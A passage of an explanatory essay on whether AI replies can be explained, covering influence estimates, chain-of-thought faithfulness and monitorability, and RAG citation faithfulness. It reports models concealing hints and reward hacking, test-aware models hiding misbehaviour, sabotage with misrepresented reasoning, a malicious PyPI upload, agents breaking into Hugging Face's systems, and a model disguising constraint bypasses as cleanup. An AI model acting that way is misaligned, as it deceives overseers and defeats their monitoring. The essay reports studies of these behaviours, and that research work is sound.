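Influence estimates address the causal question. They ask how the probability of a reply would have changed if a certain document had counted for more or less in training. Retraining a large model for every document is out of the question, so researchers approximate the answer. One of the simpler methods, TracIn, follows from how training works. A training step on a document moves the parameters against the *gradient*, the list of numbers that says how the loss changes with each parameter. To a first approximation,

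`change in the reply's loss = −η × (document's gradient · reply's gradient)`

where η is the size of the step. Imagine a network with only two parameters, a document with the gradient (2, −1) and a reply with the gradient (1, −3). Their product is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−3) = 5. With η = 0.01, training on the document lowers the reply's loss by about 0.05. If the reply is a "Yes" that had a probability of 63%, it rises to about 66%. TracIn adds up these effects over snapshots saved during training.

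Each gradient in a real network has billions of entries, and Barez and colleagues devote part of their survey to the resulting computing and memory problems. Some other methods also estimate how the rest of the training data would counteract a document's effect on the parameters, while others learn from many retrained models. The direct check is to remove the high-scoring documents, retrain the model and see whether the reply changes, but this is practical only for small models or short stages of training.

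Influence estimates can at least represent an answer that drew on many sources, which word matching would miss. If the false yes drew on another airline's refund policy and thousands of friendly customer-service replies, each could receive a score, giving the investigator a long list of small contributions instead of a single source.

### Networks trained to be easier to read

A developer can also make the network itself simpler. Training with sparse weights forces most of the parameters to be exactly zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. (A sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active, but leaves the original network's connections as they are.)

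OpenAI researchers published small transformers of this kind in November 2025. In one example, they traced the connections a network used to close quoted text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Researchers can test such an account by deleting everything outside the traced part and checking that the network can still do the task, and separately by deleting only the traced part and checking that it no longer can.

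Of the approaches here, this one comes closest to building a generator from what Wahde and Virgolin call interpretable primitives. Training still determines what each part does, so someone has to work that out, but the parts are much less entangled. These networks need far more computation than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, so an airline can't yet buy a competitive chatbot built this way. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) saw some progress on inherently interpretable models but no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for the most capable ones.

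### Complete understanding or useful tools

Many of these tools grew out of the ambition to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes this as the long-standing aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. Achieving it could answer the fourth question, about everything a chatbot can ever say, which can't be answered by explaining individual replies, however many.

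In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had stopped pursuing this aim as its main goal over the past year. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed by the progress, including their own, and thought that most existing techniques worked poorly on important aspects of current models, such as long chains of reasoning and tool use. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged in hindsight that measuring reconstruction error had taught them little about what the features were useful for.

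The team had expected classifiers built on readable features to cope better with unfamiliar text, but in practical tests they generally didn't. The features did help uncover things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals of whether a model has information about a person or place. The team now recommends trying the simplest method first and judging every method by its results on a concrete task.

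Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in certain safety tests, apparently because it detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with being tested, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. This partial understanding of the model was enough to show that the original test result was misleading.

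Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey wants research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes methods for reading activations more urgent. Another is that Anthropic has had to investigate real incidents and explain publicly what caused them. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis of monitors for models in use, though they aren't reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

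Some researchers think it is too early to give up on complete understanding. One reply to Nanda and colleagues' post argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific discoveries, and that demanding a payoff within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Nanda and colleagues grant that this may be true and that part of the field should keep trying, but they expect curiosity-driven work to attract enough people anyway.

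More recent evidence suggests that individual neurons may be easier to interpret than previously thought. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known unreadable neurons and that researchers can study neurons directly. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job (counting positive and negative responses separately), and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The exact share depends on what counts as one job and how far the audit includes weak responses.

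Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether such neurons are useful. Without extra training, selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. This makes it less likely that investigators will always need a sparse autoencoder, with its faults, to begin.

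Even if we knew what each neuron does, we would still need to understand how neurons interact. Every keyword in ELIZA's script is readable, yet changing the rank of "hi" can break a reply about somebody's father. Qwen3-32B has more than a million neurons, and we can't tell what they will do together from a list of what each one does. Barez and colleagues warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence, and they treat these methods as one source of evidence alongside tests of behaviour. That seems the right way to use them when investigating a chatbot's reply.

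### The five questions, and who can ask them

Current tools can only partly explain the steps that led to a reply. A specialist with an attribution graph can sometimes show that one route outweighed another, as with 491 and 492. An NLA can suggest what the network had picked up from the passenger's question, but the specialist would need to confirm it by other means.

The source of the content is easiest to find when the model copied wording from its training text and its developer published that text. In other cases the source can only be estimated, and the airline would normally have to ask the developer to do this.

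The tools also help with the third question by suggesting which changes to try. If explanations of the bereavement reply kept mentioning refunds, a tester could reword the question to rule refunds out and see whether the chatbot still answered yes. Like swapping vodka for champagne, this test requires only ordinary access to the chatbot. Steering instead shows which change inside the network alters the reply, and there may be no wording that produces that change.

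None of the tools can list everything a neural generator might say, so a regulator who wants assurance that no customer will ever get the false promise has to rely on testing or on limits outside the network.

Finding the cause of an error is most useful for correcting it, because a developer who discovers mistranslated training examples can remove them and train again. Checking that the correction worked is harder. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Similarly, if an airline trained its chatbot to stop making the false promise, the old answer could remain in the network and reappear in response to wording that no one had tested.

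Most of this work requires the model's weights or activations, and a company that rents its chatbot over the internet doesn't get either. The passenger has even less information. An airline that runs an open model can do more, since Anthropic has released its NLA code along with trained NLAs for several such models, but it still needs someone who can tell a recurring theme from an invented detail.

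Even outside experts invited by a developer may lack access to the model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer could either.

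## Whether a generator's stated reasons can be believed

The passenger can't see the activations of the airline's neural generator, but she can ask it why it said yes. Suppose it answers, "Because our policy allows late claims." The generator produced that sentence the same way it produced the yes, by adding her question to the conversation and predicting one token after another. It didn't consult a log of the earlier calculation. "Because our policy allows" is a likely way for a customer-service reply to begin, so the generator could give this reason even if the yes came from another airline's refund policy.

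The network can still give a true explanation, because while writing it, attention can draw on the numbers computed for earlier tokens, which contain some information about whatever produced the "yes". But training does little to encourage this. Pretraining rewards explanations that resemble the ones people write, and tuning rewards explanations that people like, but neither checks an explanation against the calculation.

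In October 2025, Anthropic researchers reported inserting the activations for a concept into Claude Opus 4.1 and asking the model whether it noticed anything. At best, it named the right concept about 20% of the time. Self-reports can therefore have some basis in a network's internal state, though not a reliable one.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compares a self-explanation with the calculation it was meant to describe. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, then drew an attribution graph of the answer. The graph showed two parallel routes, one that estimated the sum's approximate size and another that used only the last digits to establish that the sum ends in 5. Only one number in a range such as 88 to 97 ends in 5, so the two results together give 95.

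When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method works, but the graph showed nothing like it. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to do addition separately, by whatever method reduced its errors.

The graph describes a substitute for part of the network, and sums are a narrow test. But this is still one of the clearest examples of a plausible explanation that isn't faithful, because the explanation consists of specific steps that researchers could look for.

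If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, the same words might have been an accurate explanation, because the model could have used the written 1 to calculate the tens digit.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to produce a chain of thought, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, before the answer. Each token of the chain becomes input for the tokens after it, so the chain can affect the answer, unlike an explanation that the model writes afterwards.

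However, the answer may not depend on the chain, even though it could. If it does, something missing from the chain may have determined the chain's content. Suppose the passenger adds, "A friend told me I can claim later." The chatbot might write that bereaved people often book in a hurry, that a fair airline would allow for this, and that the answer is therefore yes. The answer may depend on those sentences, but the chatbot might not have written them without the remark about the friend.

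### Planted hints

Researchers test for such omissions by adding a known influence to the prompt. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions. They either began the prompt with worked examples in which the right answer was always (A), or added a remark suggesting a particular answer. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations for answers that followed the added pattern or suggestion, only one mentioned it.

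One question asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence. Given ordinary examples, the model wrote that Rooney is a footballer and that the eighteen-yard box is part of football, and answered that the sentence was plausible. Given examples where the answer was always (A), which in this question meant "implausible", it wrote that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf. A reader who saw only the second explanation would think the model had made a mistake about sport.

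These models had no special training in reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) repeated the test on two that did, using six kinds of hint. One kind was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, and another was a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer key. The researchers asked each question with and without the hint and kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Among these, they counted how often the chain of thought mentioned using the hint.

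Some switches happen by chance, so the researchers estimated the share that the hint really caused:

`α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)`

Here p is how often the model switches to the hinted answer, q is how often it switches to any other answer, and n is the number of options. Suppose there are four options, and the model switches to the hinted answer in 30% of cases and to one of the two remaining options in 6%. Chance would then account for about 3 of the 30 percentage points, so α is 0.9. If 18% of the switched replies mention the hint, the adjusted rate is 18% / 0.9, or 20%.

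On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six environments, each with a planted flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of prompts, but in five of the environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

How often a model acknowledges a hint varies a lot with the kind of hint. In a test on 445 logic puzzles described in *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so no single percentage can measure how faithful a model is. Training in reasoning does seem to help. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's model without that training.

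An airline's customers don't plant hints in their questions, so it matters whether models also give reasons that didn't decide their answers when there are no hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for contradictions on ordinary questions. A model might say yes both when asked whether X is larger than Y and when asked whether Y is larger than X, with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments didn't decide the answer. GPT-4o-mini showed such rationalization on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on 0.04%. The test finds only contradictions, so it can miss a model that is wrong in a consistent way.

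### Changing the reasoning to see if the answer changes

Other tests alter the chain of thought itself. Suppose a chatbot works out a baggage charge by writing "two bags at $35 is $70, plus a $15 fee". A researcher changes $70 to $80 and lets the model continue. If it answers $95, it used the written figure. If it points out the error and answers $85, the text is still a fair record of how it reached the answer. If it answers $85 without comment, it obtained the figure some other way. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) calls the second case a faithful recovery and the third an unfaithful one.

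In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them. The models often gave the same answer anyway, though how often depended on the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which also injects errors and observes the continuation, links this variation to difficulty, finding that written reasoning can have no effect on the answer to an easy problem but contribute to the answer on harder ones. A 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, described in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

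A chain of thought can also help a model reach its answer without being written for a reader. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites an argument that the chain is best regarded as an "externalized computational state", something like a scratchpad. Notes on a scratchpad may be essential to a calculation and still mislead anyone who reads them as an explanation.

### When a model has to write

The best argument for reading chains of thought comes from a design limit. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many consecutive steps before it must produce a token, and a longer calculation has to pass through the text. If a task is hard enough, some of the reasoning must appear in the chain, where a person or a second model can look for it.

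One of Anthropic's results seems to contradict this, because its models disclosed hints less often on harder questions. But a hint that states the answer is easy to use, however hard the question is. When researchers at METR made the hints so hard to use that a model had to work out their meaning in writing, the reasoning nearly always revealed them. This suggests that a chain of thought is poor evidence about small influences, such as the friend's remark, and better evidence about a plan with many steps.

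*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, among others, recommends monitoring written reasoning on these grounds, alongside other safety methods. Monitorability requires less than faithfulness. The text can leave out parts of the calculation, as long as a monitor can tell from it whether the model did a certain thing.

OpenAI's monitorability tests have a model perform a task, after which a monitor (another model) answers a question about what it did. Researchers combine two rates into one score:

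`g-mean² = share of bad runs flagged × share of good runs cleared`

A monitor that flags 90% of bad runs and clears 80% of good ones scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors given only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors given its reasoning. *Monitoring monitorability* adds that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so a developer can sometimes replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which gives the same ability and better oversight but uses more computing power.

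Chains of thought have already revealed conduct that final answers concealed. In one test, Anthropic had its models continue a task in which an earlier step had undermined some research. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it was much more likely than the other models to misrepresent its reasoning in its outputs, which someone reading only those outputs would have missed.

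Other chains of thought are harder to interpret. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. An investigator can read what the model wrote before it acted, but can't tell from the text whether it would have stopped if it had written "this is real".

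### GPT-6 Astra's shorter chains

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the difference to shorter chains of thought that leave out the evidence a monitor needs, including some that are empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closes when the chains are longer.

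In a few tests, a model's stated reasons are still misleading. In one, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, while the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent medical rationale. Turpin and colleagues had found the same pattern three years earlier. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than its predecessor's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better than before. In another test, on coding tasks that could not be completed honestly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as routine code cleanup.

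Astra can also follow instructions about how its reasoning should look. OpenAI measures this by adding a rule to a test question, such as avoiding certain words in the chain of thought. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. When a user asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about something else, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window in its chain of thought, then gave the right name, which can't have come from anything in the chain.

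OpenAI had earlier welcomed its models' poor control over their reasoning as a sign that they would struggle to hide that reasoning. It had also found that control decreased with more training after pretraining. With Astra, control increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI doesn't yet know why. It is fairly confident that its training did not directly grade the reasoning to any significant extent. Such grading would have been an obvious possible cause, because in a 2025 OpenAI experiment, penalising a model for writing about cheating partly taught it to cheat without writing about it.

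The change does coincide with an increase in what Astra can do without written reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measure this ability by how long a person would need for the same task, and find that this time has doubled roughly every year. They estimate that GPT-5.5 could answer, with 50% reliability, questions that take people about three minutes. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that Astra may have raised that figure about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity, since models now need written reasoning for fewer tasks.

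OpenAI points out that most of the worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so its reasoning should remain visible on tasks that still require writing it out. Astra also received fewer flags for serious misconduct on 54,218 simulated coding tasks, with 34 compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI identified misconduct by judging the chain of thought, and a model that reveals less there could get fewer flags for the same conduct. Tests that score actions directly are more reassuring. On a simulated message board containing instructions to misbehave, GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

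Developers have begun to supplement a model's stated reasons with readings of its activations. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge linked a specific choice the model made to internal signs that it was treating the situation as a test, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse as a result.

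Few people outside the developers can read a model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI invited Apollo Research to test Astra for deception, but Apollo had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 because Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought. An airline's customers usually get only the chatbot's reply and any reasons in it.

### Readers who trust a wrong answer more

A generator's stated reasons affect how much people believe. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge factual claims with the help of either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from a search. The two groups were about equally accurate, and those who read explanations were faster. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. Showing arguments both for and against the claim reduced this problem, but people were no more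 accurate overall than with the search passages.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to express doubt wherever the model had given its answer a low probability. The airline could do the same, but this wouldn't help when the network gave a high probability to a false yes.

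*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers if the explanation contradicted itself or the reply came with sources. A passenger who reads "Yes, because claims must reach us before departure" may notice the contradiction. If the reply is "Yes, because our policy allows late claims", it is consistent, and she would have to find the policy to learn that the reason is false.

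## Whether citations explain a generated answer

The passenger could find the policy more easily if the chatbot linked to it. Many chatbots now do this with *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a neural generator writes its answer from retrieved passages, often with citations. This seems to let readers trace a reply back to something a person wrote, as they can with a retrieval-based chatbot but not with a plain generator.

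### From retrieved passage to citation

When the question arrives, the program searches the airline's documents, by shared words or by embeddings, and keeps the best few passages. It numbers them and pastes them into the generator's input with the question and instructions. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) used a typical prompt, which instructs the generator to use only the numbered passages, end every sentence with one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages don't contain the answer. The generator then writes its reply, including the citation markers.

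Suppose the search finds two passages:

1. Bereavement fares: claims must reach us before departure.
2. Refunds: customers may claim up to 90 days after travel.

A retrieval-based chatbot would have to send a stored text unchanged, but the generator writes a new text with the passages as input. It could write "Yes, you can claim the bereavement fare up to 90 days after your flight" and cite passage 1, although neither passage contains that rule. It may have mixed up the two passages or drawn on another airline's policy from its training text. Researchers call this second source *parametric memory* because the information is stored in the network's parameters.

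The program can log which passages it retrieved, so an investigator can learn what text the generator was given, but not which passage, if any, led to the answer "yes". The citation is supposed to show that, but the network produces the citation marker by predicting the next token, just as it produces the word "yes". Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, therefore treat citations written along with an answer as a kind of self-explanation, open to the same doubts about faithfulness as written reasoning.

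Other systems write the answer first and then look for passages to attach to it. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on four datasets. It found a trade-off between how much of an answer has citations and how often the citations are correct. In both approaches, the quality of the search mattered most. A citation attached afterwards can still help a reader check the answer, but Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, because the system picks them without considering how it produced the answer.

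### Right for the wrong reason

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document affected the statement. Most evaluations test only whether the document supports the statement, which Wallat and colleagues call *correctness*.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model retrieves one document that contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and another about Berlin's nightlife. If it takes the answer from the first document and cites that document, the citation is faithful. But it may instead produce an answer learned in training and cite the first document because the text matches that answer. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and they call this *post-rationalization*. The model might also cite the nightlife document merely because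 it contains the word "Berlin", and that citation would be both post-rationalized and wrong.

A reader sees the same text in the first two cases, so they can't tell the cases apart by comparing the answer with the document.

A citation can be informative without meeting the definition of a trustworthy one. If the airline's chatbot took "90 days" from the refund passage and cited that passage, the citation would fail the second condition, because a rule about refunds doesn't support a claim about bereavement fares. It would still help an investigator find the source of the mistake.

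### Planting words in the wrong passage

If a citation reflects real use of a document, adding an irrelevant document shouldn't change it as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically for RAG. They gave it five Wikipedia passages for each of 1,444 real user questions. Following Cohere's prompt, the model first predicted which passages were relevant and which to cite. Although the citations count as part of the answer, the model then wrote an answer without them before writing the cited version.

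The researchers took a short cited statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a document on another subject, and asked the question again. The added words didn't make that document a real source for the answer, so the researchers counted a citation of it as a sign of post-rationalization.

The model cited the doctored document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, in 57% when the model had identified it as relevant but hadn't cited it, and in 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

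Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. However, the experiment measures how often planted words mislead a model, and an airline's policy pages don't contain planted words. The share of everyday citations that are post-rationalized could be much lower.

### A control for the planting test

Khan and Bhuyan pointed out in September 2026 that the test lacked a control. A model might have cited some of the doctored passages anyway, so they measured

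`effect of planting = share cited with the planted words − share cited without them`

Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and planted four consecutive words from its answer in one of its passages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still among its passages.

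For retrieved passages that the original answer hadn't cited, the control has to be zero, because removing the four planted words restores the original prompt, and a model that always picks the highest-scoring token will repeat its original answer. For passages swapped in from another question, the researchers had to run the control. The model and three others like it cited these passages without the planted words in 17 of 7,625 cases.

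The control made a large difference for passages that the answer had already cited for another sentence. The researchers had selected these passages because the model cited them before planting, so the citation rate of 79% to 90% after planting does not measure the effect of planting. Counting only citations attached to the planted claim gave an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points.

Khan and Bhuyan's main measure uses the retrieved but uncited passages. They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for correct final answers:

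| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

On two of the datasets, the original model moved its citation to the wrong passage about one time in seven. Training for correct answers produced no detectable improvement. The only statistically reliable change was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did worse. The study could detect a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a small improvement but not a large one. This result is to be expected, because the reward depended on the answer and not on whether the citation was right.

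However, the conditions were unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to run their own searches. Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages so that the models could differ only in how they cited them. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The original model declined 37%.

Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading of the test. After planting, the cartoon summary does contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the", so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check cases by hand to see how often this applies. Even on that reading, the model cited a sentence fragment instead of a proper source. But the test doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model could have taken the actor's name from the article and then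 attached the wrong citation number.

### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

The control is zero for this kind of passage, so it can't have cut the rate of post-rationalization from 57% to 14%.

The two teams counted differently. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the old statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. If Wallat and colleagues had counted every case, their 12% for random documents (116 of 936) would have been about 9% (116 of 1,344), and their 57% would have been between 36% and 40%.

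The citation format probably matters too. Command R+ can attach several documents to one statement, so it could cite the doctored document in addition to the right one. Khan and Bhuyan allowed one citation per sentence and discarded answers that broke the rule, so their model could cite the doctored document only by leaving out the right one. The models also differ greatly in size and training, and the teams chose the planted words differently. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which model cites more faithfully.

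### Changing the facts in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether answers came from the passages by changing facts in them. They picked a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one in every passage, and asked again. A model that gives the false number must have got it from the passages, while one that repeats the true number must have relied on memory.

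When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered "June 29, 1967" with two citations. The answer is wrong, but the citations accurately show where it came from. When the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model correctly answered 1037 but cited two passages that no longer contained that date.

Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory. Among the five Qwen models, the rate rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model. In the four largest models tested, answers from memory had citations about as often as the other answers did. All 35 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from memory included a citation.

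These rates depend on how believable the false year is. Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory 4.6% of the time when the false year was two to five years from the truth, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model may use a passage only when it seems reasonable, so the test partly measures good judgement. Small oversights in the test also affect the rates. Abbas and colleagues at first forgot to change the passages' titles, so a model could still read "2016" in "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

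Abbas and colleagues then tried software that checks whether a passage supports a statement, a common way of evaluating citations. It did no better than chance at identifying answers the model had given from memory. They explain that a model answering from memory selects a citation that agrees with its answer, so the software has no mismatch to detect. That is a good explanation for ordinary use, but in their experiment the cited passages contradicted the answers from memory. A person comparing 1037 with 1866 would have noticed the contradiction, so this result mainly shows that the software overlooks changed numbers.

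### Inside the decision to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of a network that decide whether to add a citation. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They copied activations from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference for starting a citation, as opposed to ending the sentence, moved:

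`score = (preference after copying − preference with irrelevant document) / (preference with relevant document − preference with irrelevant document)`

For example, the preference might be 3 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying an activation raises the second value to 0.5, the score is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5, which means that activation accounts for half of the difference.

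Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. Copying the activation at the word "Uganda" between two runs with the same question could restore or remove the citation. The activation at the answer was not among the most important. When the researchers strengthened the parts of the model involved in citing by 20%, the model added over 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers hardly changed.

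If a model cited sources by drawing on its record of where the answer came from, the activation at the answer should strongly affect the citation. These results suggest that citing and answering are partly separate processes, which would explain how planted words can change which source a model cites without changing its answer. But van Dort and Heuss studied one small model and didn't trace how it produced its answers, so the two processes may overlap more than they appear to.

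### Citations in Google's AI Overviews

Outsiders can't run these experiments on most commercial systems, but they can check whether the cited pages support the answers. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, work much like RAG and reach billions of people.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026 and used a language model to split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of these claims. Most of the unsupported claims did not appear in the pages, while 2.7% of all claims contradicted them. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but its sources described a flight around the Moon that did not enter orbit.

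In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues found much worse results for 3,611 health questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that the cited pages supported only 47.1% of the cited statements that could be checked. The estimate rises to 56.7% after correcting for the automatic checker, which was stricter than people. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice.

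The health questions were longer and harder than trending searches, which may explain part of the gap. The studies also judged support differently. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview, including support in broader terms, while Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against its own citations.

A third analysis, by the AI company Oumi, counted whole answers. The Decoder reports that among correct overviews, the share whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, even though accuracy improved. These results are compatible with the 11% figure, which counts individual claims. The overviews in Xu and colleagues' study contained about 13 claims each, so if 11% of claims are unsupported and they are scattered at random, about 78% of overviews will contain at least one unsupported claim.

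Results for other systems vary just as widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of long research reports on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

All these figures measure correctness, so they can't show how often the systems post-rationalize. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate by doctors' criteria, and that overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. These results hint that Google's model answered mostly from memory and found sources later. But the results could look the same if the model had learned from the pages it now cites, or if those pages were incomplete, and Agnoli and colleagues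 say their data can't show which explanation is right.

### Checking the claim and explaining the reply

Faithfulness hardly matters to the passenger. If the chatbot cites the bereavement policy, she can open it, read that claims must arrive before departure, and learn that the chatbot's "yes" is wrong, even if the chatbot never used the passage. But she has to open it, and Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely check overviews against their sources and place more trust in answers that have citations.

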